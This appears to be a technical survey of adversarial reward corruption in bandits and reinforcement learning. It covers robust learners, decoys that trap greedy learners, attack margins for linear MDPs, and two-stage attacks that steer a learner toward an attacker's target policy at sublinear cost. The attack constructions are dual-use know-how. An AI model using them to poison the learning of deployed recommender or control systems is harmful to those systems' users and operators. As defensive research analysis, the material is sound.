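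The version of Robust Phase Elimination for unknown C starts with a large allowance for corruption and halves it each epoch. An attacker can make it drop the best arm late in the run, but only if some remaining arm is nearly as good. This adds a term of order C² to the regret, and that term reaches order T when C reaches √T. CW-OFUL with a guess of √T for C does better when C is below √T, because its regret does not rise with C in that range.

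Two assumptions let a learner get past the √T limit. The first is that the arms' features vary randomly in every direction from round to round. Under this assumption, Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is of order (√(dT) + C log T) divided by a measure of how varied the features are, ignoring logarithms in the first term. The learner doesn't know C. It also never explores on purpose, but the varied features still give it data about every direction, so an attacker cannot hide a good arm by altering a few rewards.

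The other assumption is that the attacker is weak. Under this assumption, Wei and colleagues' method, COBE, turns any learner that needs to know C into one that doesn't. Like the layered learner of Lykouris and colleagues, COBE picks one of several copies of the learner at random in each round. Each copy uses a guess for C twice as large as the one before, and copies with larger guesses get fewer rounds. A rarely used copy is exposed to little of the corruption, so it can guard against a large total without exploring much more than the others. If a copy earns clearly less than one with a larger guess, its guess must have been too small, and COBE drops that copy.

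Unlike the layered learner, COBE doesn't multiply the regret by C. He and colleagues note that COBE with CW-OFUL has regret of order d√T + dC for unknown C, under the weak measure of C. The method fails against a strong attacker, who can wait to see which copy is running and use the whole budget on that copy's rounds.

### What weak corruption saves

If a learner does know the budget, it can also gain from facing a weak attacker. Liu and colleagues write C for the strong measure of corruption and C∞ for the weak one, which is never smaller. They prove that the least regret in a linear bandit with fixed arms is of order

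d√T + min{dC, √d·C∞},

up to logarithms. Suppose there are 25 features and the weak attacker alters every arm's reward equally, so that both measures come to 1,000. The corruption term is then 5,000 instead of 25,000. In the earlier example of an attacker who planned to alter only the reward of an ad with a 1% chance of appearing, C was about 30 and C∞ was 3,000. With 25 features, the strong bound gives 750 and the weak one 15,000, so the strong bound is the useful one.

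Liu and colleagues' learner, which achieves this, is a small variation on Robust Phase Elimination. Both compute the proportions in which to play the arms. Robust Phase Elimination then plays each arm a fixed number of times, whereas Liu and colleagues' learner picks an arm at random for each play, using those proportions as probabilities. To get the better of the two bounds, the designer has to choose which allowance the learner uses, √d·C∞ or dC.

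This change is necessary because, as Liu and colleagues prove, every deterministic learner has regret of order at least d√T + d·C∞ in some environment. An attacker can predict a deterministic learner's actions and so keep C∞ equal to C, which means the lower bound for strong corruption applies. CW-OFUL is deterministic, so a weak attacker can do as much harm to it as a strong one.

### When the clean rewards are adversarial too

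In all these results, the clean rewards come from one fixed parameter vector. Liu and colleagues also considered a setting in which an adversary picks a new parameter vector every round and an attacker then corrupts the observed rewards. The learner cannot treat the corruption as another change of parameters, because the attacker may alter each arm's reward separately, in a way that no parameter vector would produce.

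Under weak corruption, the paper's learner matches the regret possible with a fixed parameter. Under strong corruption, the paper achieves regret of √(d³T) + dC, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds and C is the amount of corruption. It leaves open whether d√T + dC is possible. With 25 features and a million rounds, the first terms of these two bounds are 125,000 and 25,000.

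Di and Gu closed this gap in October 2026 for a learner that knows C. The obstacle was that learners for adversarial rewards give heavy weight to rarely drawn arms. Di and Gu's learner, CRW-FTRL, keeps a number called a radius for each arm. One unit of corruption can move an arm's estimated reward by at most about three times that arm's radius, no matter which arm the learner drew. The radii never shrink, so the total error that corruption causes in an arm's estimate is at most about 3C times the arm's final radius. The learner gives each arm a bonus proportional to its radius, large enough to offset this error if an attacker pushed the estimate down.

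With K arms, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC. If the arms form a continuous set, the learner replaces the set with a fine grid, and the regret is of order d√T + dC. The grid's size grows exponentially with d, so this version is impractical for more than a few features. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same regret.

### Reinforcement learning

In an MDP, an attacker may be able to alter the transitions between states as well as the rewards. Wei and colleagues cite a proof that sublinear regret is impossible if the transitions can change without limit. They therefore count changes to both rewards and transitions in C, and they assume weak corruption.

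The table omits logarithms and the dependence on the number of features and steps. The examples use a million episodes and C = 100. The rows for Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues show bounds from a 2021 paper, as reported by Wei and colleagues. None of these learners needs to know C.

| Setting | Learner | Regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 |
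| Finitely many states | COBE with an optimistic tabular learner | √T + C | 1,100 |
| Linear MDP | Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | √T + C²√T | 10 million |
| Linear MDP | COBE with LSVI-UCB | √T + √(CT) | 11,000 |
| Linear MDP | COBE with VARLin | √T + C | 1,100 |
| Linear MDP | COBE with uncertainty weighting | √T + C | 1,100 |

For finitely many states, Wei and colleagues can also replace √T with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. In linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB has the same weakness as widened LinUCB, which explains the √(CT) term. VARLin avoids this term, but it is computationally inefficient and its bound grows quickly with the number of features.

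*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extended the uncertainty weighting of He and colleagues to reinforcement learning. For linear MDPs with episodes of H steps, it gives a regret bound of d^1.5·H√T + dHC, compared with d^4.5·H√T + d⁴HC for VARLin. With ten features (d = 10), both terms are smaller by a factor of 1,000.

Liu and colleagues later applied such learners to a problem with no attacker, a linear MDP whose rewards are not exactly linear. They assumed that the error for each policy is at most a small fraction of that policy's shortfall from the best one. If the error is treated as corruption, a learner that makes few mistakes also faces little corruption, and its regret stays sublinear.

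### Why these learners remain attackable

CW-OFUL can withstand any corruption budget C that is o(T) if it knows C. Yet Wang and colleagues proved that in a linear bandit with a positive attack margin, an attacker can steer every no-regret learner with o(T) total corruption. These results are compatible because a learner must be tuned to a particular budget, and the attacker may choose the budget afterwards.

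Tuning also makes the learner harder to attack. Wang and colleagues' attack needs total corruption of at most 2R(T)/ε*, where R(T) is the learner's clean regret and ε* is the attack margin. For CW-OFUL with a guess of C̄, the clean regret is of order d√T + dC̄, so a larger guess raises both the regret and the corruption an attack needs. The table lists both for two features and a margin of 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

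| Rounds | Corruption the learner is tuned to withstand | Clean regret, at most | Cost of a successful attack, at most | Attack cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | T^0.5 = 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| 1 million | T^0.8 ≈ 63,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | T^0.5 ≈ 32,000 | 126,000 | 253,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | T^0.8 ≈ 15.8 million | 31.8 million | 63.5 million | 0.06 |

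In the second row, the regret guarantee prevents an attacker with total corruption below 63,000 from installing an inferior target whose gap is large enough. With total corruption of 256,000, an attacker can make the learner play the target in at least 872,000 of the million rounds. The designer has multiplied the corruption the attack requires by 32 and raised the bound on clean regret by the same factor.

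Over longer runs, the attack cost still shrinks relative to T. Both the regret and the attack cost grow as T^0.8, so the cost per round has fallen from 0.26 to 0.06 at a billion rounds. Tuning the learner to T^0.9 raises the attack cost, but it remains sublinear. The attack cost can become linear only if C̄ grows in proportion to T, and then the guarantee no longer ensures that the learner is no-regret.

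The √T limit for learners that don't know C is also a worst-case result over environments. It doesn't apply to plain LinUCB when every inferior arm has a negative attack margin. In that case, LinUCB's regret stays sublinear under any o(T) corruption without a guess about the budget, even though its clean regret is of order √T.

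## 2025 to 2026: Learners misled without an attacker

A learner can also settle on an inferior arm when nobody alters its rewards. This happens most easily to a greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose ads A and B have click rates of 0.60 and 0.45, and the learner starts with one view of each. With probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, A gets no click and B gets one. A's average is then 0, while B's stays above 0 however many views it gets, so the learner never shows A again.

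Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner can get stuck like this. They studied this because exploration burdens the users who get the inferior option, and because a platform where people pick products by their reviews can't force anyone to explore. The false models that trap a greedy learner are the ones an attacker needs in a linear bandit, although the paper doesn't consider attackers.

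### Decoys

The learner in this work is given a set of reward functions that includes the true one. Each function assigns a mean reward to every arm. In each round, the greedy learner picks the function with the best least-squares fit to its data and plays that function's best arm.

A decoy is a false function in the set whose best arm is suboptimal under the true function but has the same mean reward under both. Suppose the set contains only two functions, which give the click rates of A and B as (0.60, 0.45) and (0.30, 0.45). If the first function is true, the second is a decoy. Its best arm is B, which has a click rate of 0.45 under both functions, so the learner can show B forever without learning which function is true. If the second function is true, the first is not a decoy, because showing its best arm, A, soon reveals a click rate of 0.30 instead of 0.60.

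A problem without decoys is self-identifiable, meaning that the mean reward of any suboptimal arm is enough to show that the arm is suboptimal. For example, if the platform knows that the two click rates add up to 1.05, showing B reveals that B's rate is 0.45 and therefore that A's is 0.60.

For finite sets of reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy learner has sublinear expected regret from any honest starting data exactly when the problem is self-identifiable. Without decoys, regret with K arms is at most of order (K/Γ)² log T, plus the rounds spent on starting data, where Γ is the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between the true function and any other in the set. With a decoy, a learner that starts with one reward from each arm has a positive chance of playing the decoy's best arm forever, so its expected regret is linear.

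The proof of success follows a suboptimal arm that the learner has played more than about K log T / Γ² times:

1. The arm's average is now within Γ/2 of its true mean.
2. Any function that gives this arm a different mean fits the data worse than the true function does, so the learner's chosen function must give the arm its true mean.
3. Because there are no decoys, the arm is suboptimal under every such function, and the learner doesn't play it again.

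The proof of failure requires two unlucky events. The starting rewards from every arm except the decoy's best arm must fall close to the decoy's values, and the average reward from that best arm must stay close to its true mean from then on. The learner then keeps choosing the decoy, and its later data never contradict the decoy. An attacker on a linear bandit deliberately creates the same situation.

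The proven lower bound on the chance of getting stuck is e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is some constant and Γ is now measured from the decoy. This bound is tiny. With ten arms and Γ = 0.1, the exponent is of order −1,000. The true chance can be far higher, and is 18% in the example of the two ads.

Self-identifiable problems are easy for other learners too. Slivkins and colleagues show that, on these problems, regret is sublinear for any learner that stops playing an arm once the data have established its mean reward and so shown it to be suboptimal. The greedy learner succeeds because the problem is easy, much as LinUCB resists attack without any special defence when the environment is intrinsically robust.

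### Most linear bandits in the study have decoys

To apply the theorem to linear bandits, Slivkins and colleagues make the set of parameters finite. With d ≥ 2 features, each entry of the parameter vector is a nonzero multiple of a step s, between −1 and 1, with s at most 1/4. The arms are any finite set of vectors with entries between −1 and 1 that includes every corner of the cube, meaning every vector made up of 1s and −1s. A decoy exists if

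|θ₁| + … + |θ_d| − 2 · (smallest |θᵢ|) ≥ d · s.

The best arm is the corner whose signs match those of θ. The second-best corner has the opposite sign at the smallest entry, and its mean reward is the left-hand side of the condition. The right-hand side is the lowest reward a best arm can have under any permitted parameter. If the condition holds, some permitted parameter makes the second-best corner the best arm without changing that corner's reward. The condition is also necessary, because only corners can be best arms and no other suboptimal corner earns more.

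For instance, with θ = (0.6, 0.3) and s = 0.1, corner (1, 1) has reward 0.9 and corner (1, −1) has reward 0.3. The decoy parameter (0.2, −0.1) leaves the reward of (1, −1) at 0.3 but lowers that of (1, 1) to 0.1.

With two features, 72% of the permitted parameters have a decoy at a step of 0.1 and 97% at a step of 0.01. With three features and a step of 0.1, the share is 99.5%. Slivkins and colleagues reach the same conclusion for bandits in which similar arms have similar rewards and for bandits whose rewards follow a polynomial.

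There are no decoys, however, when all arms share one parameter and each arm's features vary from round to round in every direction, independently of the other arms' features. Even slight variation is enough, because any way of choosing arms then produces enough data to determine the parameter. Bogunovic and colleagues relied on a similar condition when they showed that a greedy learner can tolerate corruption.

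### Decoys and attackable arms

In a linear bandit with a limit on the parameter's length, a decoy for a suboptimal arm is a permitted parameter that gives the arm its true mean reward and makes it the best arm. The program that Wang and colleagues use to compute the attack margin searches for such a parameter, so a suboptimal arm has a positive attack margin if and only if it has a decoy.

This follows from the two definitions, although Slivkins and colleagues do not mention it. They show that self-identifiability is not equivalent to knowing the best arm's value or to the Graves-Lai coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner must accept to confirm which arm is best. They cite the attack paper by Jun and colleagues, but for a confidence bound.

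In the earlier example with arms (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) and true parameter (1, 1), the parameter (−1, 0) is a decoy for (−1, 2). It keeps that arm's reward at 1 and lowers the others to 0 and −1. Arm (0, 1) has no decoy, consistent with its attack margin of −1. Without an attacker, LinUCB would soon escape the decoy by trying (1, 2) and receiving rewards of about 3. An attacker prevents this by reporting about −1 on each of those trials.

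So if every suboptimal arm has a negative margin, no small attack can install any of them, and a greedy learner with uncorrupted data has sublinear regret. Ordinary linear bandits have infinitely many possible parameters, so this conclusion needs a second theorem by Slivkins and colleagues. The theorem requires that knowing a suboptimal arm's reward to within some small error is enough to show that the arm is suboptimal. Negative margins guarantee this when the parameter's length is limited. If they didn't, there would be permitted parameters that make the arm best while changing its reward by less and less, and their limit would give the arm a margin of at least zero.

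When the margin is exactly zero, the theorem may no longer guarantee that a greedy learner succeeds. The guarantee is lost in the earlier example of a tie, where the target has no decoy but some parameters make it the best arm while changing its reward by an arbitrarily small amount.

The second theorem also covers failure, but only if the decoy stays in the set after any small change to the arms' rewards. In bandits with more arms than features, no linear function meets this condition, because the arms' rewards must satisfy a linear relation that almost any small change breaks. Slivkins and colleagues, however, suggest that nearly all linear functions meet it. In these bandits, a decoy still means that the arm is attackable, but the theorem doesn't prove that a greedy learner can get stuck on it.

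### How rare robustness against every target is

In the cube-shaped bandits, an attacker can install at least one inferior arm in nearly every environment, but this does not make most targets attackable. Corners come in opposite pairs whose rewards have opposite signs, so at least half of them earn zero or less. None of these has a decoy, because the best arm earns more than zero under every permitted parameter. Arms that are not corners never have decoys either.

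The choice of arms also makes attacks easier. Because all corners have the same length, every target with a positive mean reward is attackable unless the limit on the parameter prevents it. Other sets of arms, such as the earlier one-dimensional pair, can be robust against every target.

Such robustness is hard to achieve outside the cube too. An arm is outermost if no weighted average of the other arms lies at or beyond it in the same direction. When the limit on the parameter has no effect, every outermost inferior arm with a positive mean reward is attackable, so an environment is robust against every inferior target only if it has no such arm. This seems unlikely with many arms and several features, but neither paper measures how often it happens with features from real systems.

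### Greedy reinforcement learning

Slivkins and colleagues extended their theorem to episodes with many steps, but only for a finite set of candidate environments. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) studies infinite sets in which Q-functions are linear in known features. Its learner is LSVI-UCB without the confidence width.

In the paper's simplest example, a start page has two links, the first to a page with a reward of 0.5 and the second to a page with a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, and the learner breaks ties in favour of the first link. After one episode, the first link has a positive estimate. The second link and its page have their own coordinates, so their estimates stay at 0. The learner therefore never tries the second link, and its regret grows by 0.5 in every episode. If it broke ties in favour of the second link, it would find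 the better page in the first episode and have no regret. The decoy exists under both tie-breaking rules, so it makes failure possible but not certain.

The decoy here is an environment where the second page has a reward of 0. In general, a decoy for a suboptimal policy is another environment in the permitted class where that policy is optimal and produces the same distribution of states, actions and rewards over whole episodes as in the true environment.

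Saravanan and Salla prove that every decoy has a direction in feature space about which the policy provides no data. At some step, the features of the policy's actions have no component in this direction, but the features of another action do in some of the states the policy visits. In the example, the direction is the coordinate of the second link. In general, it comes from the last step at which the optimal values in the two environments differ in states that the policy visits. The policy's action there has the same Q-value in both environments, because its reward, next states and later values are the same, so some other action must have a different Q-value. The difference between the two Q-functions is linear in the features, and its coefficients give the direction.

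The converse requires the extra assumption that whenever such a direction exists, the class contains an environment that serves as a decoy. This closure assumption holds for tabular MDPs, where making every action in a state behave like the policy's own action produces a decoy. Every suboptimal policy in a tabular MDP therefore has a decoy.

Saravanan and Salla call the assumption mild, but it fails in the three-arm linear bandit. A learner that plays only (0, 1) gets no data about the direction (1, 0), which affects both rivals. Yet (0, 1) has no decoy, because lowering one rival raises the other. Unlike the test for unseen directions, the attack margin accounts for this. Suppose a bandit with fixed arms satisfies the assumption and some suboptimal arm is best under another parameter. Then the bandit can be self-identifiable only if all its feature vectors are multiples of one another.

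For self-identifiable environments that satisfy the assumption, the paper gives a regret bound of order √T over T episodes, up to logarithms. The bound improves to a power of log T if every suboptimal policy has at least a fixed chance of reaching a state where another action is better by a fixed amount. Both bounds grow with a quantity called leverage, which must also be finite. Leverage is high when the informative states are rare. In one of the paper's examples, a state that appears in 1 of 10,000 episodes makes leverage at least 100.

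The detailed proof of these rates has a gap when episodes have more than one step. It bounds the effect of errors in the estimated later values with an inequality that is false in general. For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, a penalty λ of 1, and 10,000 past episodes whose estimates are all off by 1, the effect is about 100, but the inequality would cap it at about 4.3. The characterisation of decoys does not depend on this inequality.

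In reinforcement learning, decoys and reward attacks no longer correspond exactly. The attacker studied by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues changes only rewards, whereas a decoy may also have different transitions where the policy never goes. A decoy must reproduce the distribution of episodes under the policy, including reward noise, while their program for linear MDPs requires only that mean rewards match along the target policy's path. An attacker who leaves those rewards unchanged also meets the stricter requirement.

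The difference in transitions matters in the earlier example, where the target policy reaches a rewarding page in 10% of episodes and a rival policy reaches it in 90%. Small attacks on rewards fail there if rewards cannot fall below 0. A decoy can keep the page's reward the same but have the rival's actions lead somewhere else. A greedy learner that doesn't know the transitions and has never tried the rival has no data to rule out the decoy, so it can get stuck on a policy that a reward attacker could not make it adopt.

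## 2026: Which linear Markov decision processes can be attacked

In a linear MDP, actions share parameters, as in a linear bandit, and the learner compares Q-values, which also include later rewards. Both make it harder for an attacker to make the learner adopt a target policy. In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues published a test that takes both into account. For a given linear MDP and target policy, the test computes an attack margin ε*. The environment is attackable if ε* is positive and intrinsically robust if ε* is negative.

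### How to calculate the attack margin

Write π† for the target policy and θₕ for the true reward parameter at step h. The attacker looks for false parameters θ̃₁, …, θ̃_H, one for each step of the episode. These imply false Q-values:

Q̃ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ̃ₕ + (expected Q̃ₕ₊₁ of the target action in the next state).

The margin is the largest ε for which some choice of false parameters meets these conditions:

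| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| Q̃ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q̃ₕ(s, a) for every other action a | The target action appears to lead every rival by at least ε |
| φ(s, π†(s))·θ̃ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ | The target policy's own rewards keep their clean means |
| ‖θ̃ₕ‖ ≤ √d | The false parameter is no longer than a true one could be |

The conditions on leads and on the target's rewards apply only to states that π† reaches with positive probability at step h. The attacker must leave the target's rewards unchanged because, as in a bandit, the total corruption from any fixed change to them would grow linearly over time.

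The attacker does not change the transitions, so the false Q-values are linear in the false parameters and the program is convex. With 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps, the program has 100 unknown parameter entries and at most 800 conditions on leads, 200 on the target's rewards and ten on length. Standard software solves problems of this size easily.

Following a policy can reveal much more about the parameters than pulling a single arm, because a policy takes different actions in different states. Suppose a site shows each visitor item A, which earns 0.4, or item B, which earns 0.6. Each item has its own feature, and its reward is the same in the morning and in the evening. The attacker wants the site to show A in the morning and B in the evening, so B must look worse than A in the morning. But the site shows B every evening and keeps seeing it earn 0.6. The false parameter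 must agree with both clean rewards, so ε* = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The attacker can more easily get the site to show A all day, even though the site then loses more. The site rarely tries B in that case, so the attacker can report a low reward each time it does, leaving the site with no honest data about B.

In general, the attacker needs some direction in feature space about which the target policy π† provides no data. If the features of π†'s actions span all d dimensions at every step, only the true parameters are consistent with its rewards, so π† cannot have a positive margin if it is suboptimal. Saravanan and Salla found that every decoy relies on the same kind of unseen direction.

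### States that the target policy never visits

The attacker doesn't care what the learner would do in states off the target's path. False rewards in those states add little to the total corruption, because the attacker gives them only in episodes in which the learner has left the path. In the earlier video-site example, a policy that shows the clip never reaches the film, so the attacker can lower the film's reward as well as the trailer's.

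States off the path still affect how much the learner gains by leaving it. The program may underestimate this gain because it assumes that a learner that leaves the path goes back to choosing the target's actions. Suppose a rival action leads to a state where the target's action earns 0 and another action earns 1. The rival action is then worth 1 more than the program assumes, and a learner given exactly the program's false rewards might prefer it.

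The attacker can correct for this by subtracting the extra value from the rival's reward in advance. The corrected rewards are still linear in the features, because the expected value of any function of the next state in a linear MDP is linear in φ(s, a). If the target has a positive lead, the correction doesn't change the target's rewards, because the extra value is then zero in every state on the path. So an attack still exists if the margin is positive and the corrected parameters satisfy the length limit.

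### A two-step example

Rangi and colleagues had proved that an attacker whose false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 cannot make a learner adopt some target policies. Their example has two pages, X and Y, and each episode has two steps. At each step the learner either stays on its page or moves to the other one. Staying earns 0.25 on X and 0.6 on Y, and moving earns 1 from either page. The attacker wants the learner always to stay.

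Suppose episodes can start on either page, so the target policy visits both. The attacker's best option is to report 0 for every move. The leads of staying over moving are then:

- At step 2, 0.25 on X and 0.6 on Y.
- At step 1 on Y, 0.95. Staying twice earns 1.2, while moving earns 0 and then 0.25 for staying on X.
- At step 1 on X, −0.1. Staying twice earns 0.5, while moving earns 0 and then 0.6 for staying on Y.

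The margin is the smallest of these leads, so ε* = −0.1. The attacker cannot lower the 0.6 reward because the learner collects it in every episode that starts on Y.

The result depends on where episodes start and on which false rewards the attacker may report:

| False rewards | Episodes start on | Attacker's best option | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | X or Y | Report 0 for every move | −0.1 |
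| Between 0 and 1 | X only | Also report 0 for staying on Y | 0.25 |
| Any that satisfy the length limit | X or Y | Report about −1.76 for moving from X at step 1 | 1.66 |

The target policy never visits Y if every episode starts on X, and the program then lets the attacker falsify all rewards at Y. The stricter rules of Rangi and colleagues forbid this.

The last row shows the program in its original form, which limits the length of the false parameters but not the range of the rewards. With one feature for each of the four page-action pairs, the length limit is √4 = 2, which allows negative rewards. For a system that learns from clicks, the program would also have to keep all false rewards between 0 and 1. This constraint is linear too, so the program stays convex.

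### Bandits and tabular MDPs as special cases

With one step and one state, Q-values are mean rewards, and the program becomes the one that Wang and colleagues use for linear bandits, except that the length limit is √d instead of 1. This difference can change whether an attack is possible. In the earlier example with arms (0, 1) and (1, 2), the attacker could only create a tie with a limit of √2. If the limit is multiplied by √2, to 2, the attacker can make (1, 2) appear to earn 0.27 while the target, (0, 1), still earns 1.

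For tabular MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover Δ₃, the limit on single alterations above which Zhang and colleagues had shown that an attack on Q-learning succeeds. If the attacker can change each reward by up to Δ and Δ exceeds Δ₃, the target can get a lead of

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃) / (1 + γ).

In the five-state chain, where Δ₃ is 0.132 and γ is 0.9, a limit of 0.2 gives a lead of about 0.07. However, the attack on which Δ₃ is based changes the target's own rewards, which is not allowed in the program for linear MDPs, so the formula does not show that an attack that needs little corruption exists.

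### A positive margin lets the attacker steer any no-regret learner

If ε* is positive, the attack works as in a bandit, with episodes in place of rounds. Each episode in which the learner leaves the path adds at least ε* to the learner's expected regret under the false rewards. A learner with regret of at most R(T) therefore leaves the path in at most R(T)/ε* episodes on average. The attacker alters at most H rewards in each of these episodes.

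The definition of attackability is slightly stricter, because it counts an episode as a success only if the learner would have chosen the target's action in every state that π† can reach, including states the episode did not reach. Suppose the learner's policy is wrong only in a state that π† reaches in 1% of episodes. Its expected loss per episode is 1% of ε*, so the limit on the number of such episodes is 100 times as high. That limit is still o(T) in a fixed environment, but rarely visited states can make an attack much slower.

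### A negative margin lets LSVI-UCB resist

For negative margins, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the argument that Wang and colleagues used for LinUCB. They suppose that an attack of cost o(T) makes LSVI-UCB follow π† in all but o(T) episodes, and derive a contradiction:

1. The learner visits every state on the path many times. If π† reaches a state with probability p, and the learner follows π† in at least two-thirds of the episodes, it collects at least about pT/3 records there, with high probability. For p = 1% and a million episodes, that is about 3,300 records.
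2. At the last step, the target's Q-values are simply its rewards, so the learner estimates them accurately despite the attack, as LinUCB does.
3. At the step before, the learner adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward. While the learner follows π†, the next state is also on the path, so its estimated value is already accurate. The same reasoning works back to the first step.
4. Comparing the target's index with its rivals', as in the proof for LinUCB, shows that the learner's own estimates describe false parameters that keep the target's clean rewards and put no rival ahead by more than a vanishing amount. This contradicts a negative margin.

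In the two-page example with rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that always stayed would learn that staying on Y earns 0.6. It would therefore estimate the value of moving from X at about 0.6 or more, compared with 0.5 for staying, and would start to move.

The proof uses a modified LSVI-UCB as the learner. Its regression penalty λ, which is 1 in the original, grows with the number of episodes t as 4HS√(dt), where S is the number of states. This makes the learner explore more, and its proven regret bound is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

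The larger penalty is meant to keep the learner's estimated parameters shorter than 1/(2S), so that the false rewards they imply satisfy the length limit, but it cannot do this in general. A learner that follows π† eventually estimates the target's Q-values accurately, and since no feature vector is longer than 1, the parameters must be at least as long as the largest of those values. In the two-page example, the target's Q-values at the first step are 0.5 and 1.2, while 1/(2S) is 0.25.

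The proof is therefore sound, and the ordinary penalty is enough, if the features alone make the margin negative. If the margin is negative only because of the length limit, LSVI-UCB can fail. Suppose the episode on pages X and Y has three steps, and staying now earns 0 on X and 1 on Y. A learner that moves from X at the first step can then earn 2 by staying on Y. To make this unattractive, the attacker must report less than −2 for the move, but the length limit allows nothing below −1.73, so ε* is −0.27. Plain LSVI-UCB doesn't check reported rewards against the limit, so if the attacker reports −3 for that move, and similarly low rewards for later moves, the learner soon settles on staying.

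### When the margin is exactly zero

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify environments with ε* = 0 as robust, although their argument covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged.

A linear bandit is a linear MDP with one step, so the attack that breaks ties in linear bandits also works here. It raises the target's reward by an amount that shrinks as T grows, and it works even if all clean and false rewards lie between 0 and 1, as linear MDPs usually require. Suppose the target arm (0, 1, 0) and the arms (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) earn 0, and the arm (0, 0, 1) earns 1. If the attacker leaves the target's reward at 0, the second and third arms' apparent rewards add up to 0, so at least one of them ties with the target or beats it. The attacker can instead make the target appear to earn a small amount g, the second and third arms 0.6g each and the fourth arm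 0, so that the target appears best.

Against the modified LSVI-UCB, whose regret is of order T^(3/4), the attacker can let g shrink as T^(−1/8). The total change to the rewards is then of order T^(7/8), up to logarithms, which is o(T). So the test does not settle the boundary case, which Balasubramanian and colleagues left out of their test for combinatorial bandits.

### Attackers who would accept any of several policies

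An attacker may care about only part of the learner's behaviour. For example, a video producer might want a site to show a certain clip on its home page and not care what other pages show. Every policy that shows the clip there is then an acceptable target, and the attack is possible if at least one of these policies has a positive margin.

If every policy the attacker would accept has a negative margin because of the features, LSVI-UCB resists the whole set. When the set is finite, the attacker can't get around this by making the learner alternate between acceptable policies so that it gathers less data about each. A learner that follows policies from the set in nearly every episode must follow at least one of them in a constant share of episodes. This gives it enough data to learn that policy's clean Q-values along its path, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

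The difficulty is the number of programs to solve. With ten other pages and two possible actions on each, 1,024 policies show the clip. Policies that behave identically on every page they visit share one program, which can reduce the number considerably.

### Attackers who do not know the environment

The test requires the true rewards and transition probabilities. For an attacker who knows only the features and the number of states, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed an attack in two stages, similar to the one for linear bandits:

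1. Before the run, the attacker looks for a Q-function, linear in the features, that puts the target's action ahead in every state under consideration. This requires no data. If there is no such function, the attacker gives up.
2. In stage one, which lasts T₁ episodes, the attacker reports rewards that would produce this Q-function. Each reward is the Q-value minus the expected value of the next state, so the attacker estimates that expected value by ridge regression on the states it observes. Once the estimates are accurate enough to guarantee the target a lead, the attacker stops adjusting the rewards. From then on, the learner follows π† in all but about √T₁ episodes, and the attacker records the clean rewards.
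3. The attacker uses these records to calculate an upper bound on each rival's clean lead over the target. It then looks for a penalty, again linear in the features, that is larger than every such lead and zero for every target action. If there is none, it gives up.
4. In stage two, the attacker subtracts the penalty whenever the learner departs from the target. It also spreads small corrections over the target's rewards, to offset the false ones that remain in the learner's data from stage one.

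The attacker estimates only the expected values it needs and not the full transition model. Ignoring logarithms, the total cost is at most of order

H·T₁ + d^(3/2)·H^(5/2)·S·(√(T₁T) + T/√T₁).

The best choice is again T₁ = √T, which gives an attack cost of order T^(3/4), the same exponent as for the attack on LinUCB. With ten features, ten steps and 20 states, the other factors multiply T^(3/4) by 200,000. Since every reward stays between 0 and 1, the attack cost can never exceed HT, which is 10T here, and the bound falls below 10T only after more than 10¹⁷ episodes.

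The theorem also has demanding conditions. The attacker must work with a set of states that contains every possible starting state and that no action leaves, so the set includes every state the learner could reach. The penalty must be zero for the target's action in all of these states, whereas the program for an attacker with full knowledge requires the target's rewards to stay the same only along the target's path. The learner must be a version of UCRL, an optimistic algorithm that estimates the transition model. The theorem also assumes, without proof, a limit on how much the false rewards from stage one can increase this learner's later regret.

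The proof also contains an error. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker replaces any negative result with 0. According to the proof, this can only lower the reward, but it actually raises the reward, which can make the penalty too small. In the two-page example, moving from X at the first step has a clean Q-value of 1.6, while staying has 0.5. With exact estimates, the attacker finds penalties that exceed every rival action's lead by 0.74, so the attack passes its own test. The penalty for moving is 1.84, but the reward can only fall from 1 to 0, so moving still earns 0.6 in total and beats staying. The guarantee requires either penalties that never exceed the clean rewards or an attacker who can report negative rewards.

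When the attacker gives up, the algorithm labels the environment non-attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that the label means only that their construction failed with the available data. A different set of states, a wider choice of false rewards or an attack that changes over time might still succeed. The label is much weaker evidence of robustness than a negative margin in the program with full knowledge.

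### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few real tasks come with features that make them linear. For their experiments, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task's rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and to FrozenLake, a small grid world with finitely many states. In each one, the attacker wanted the learner to adopt a different behaviour from the intended one:

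- In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot should run backwards.
- In MountainCar, a car should climb the hill on the left instead of the one on the right.
- In Pendulum, the learner should hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright.
- In FrozenLake, the learner should fail to reach the gift at the far corner.

To obtain target policies for the control tasks, the researchers trained a learner in a copy of the task with different rewards.

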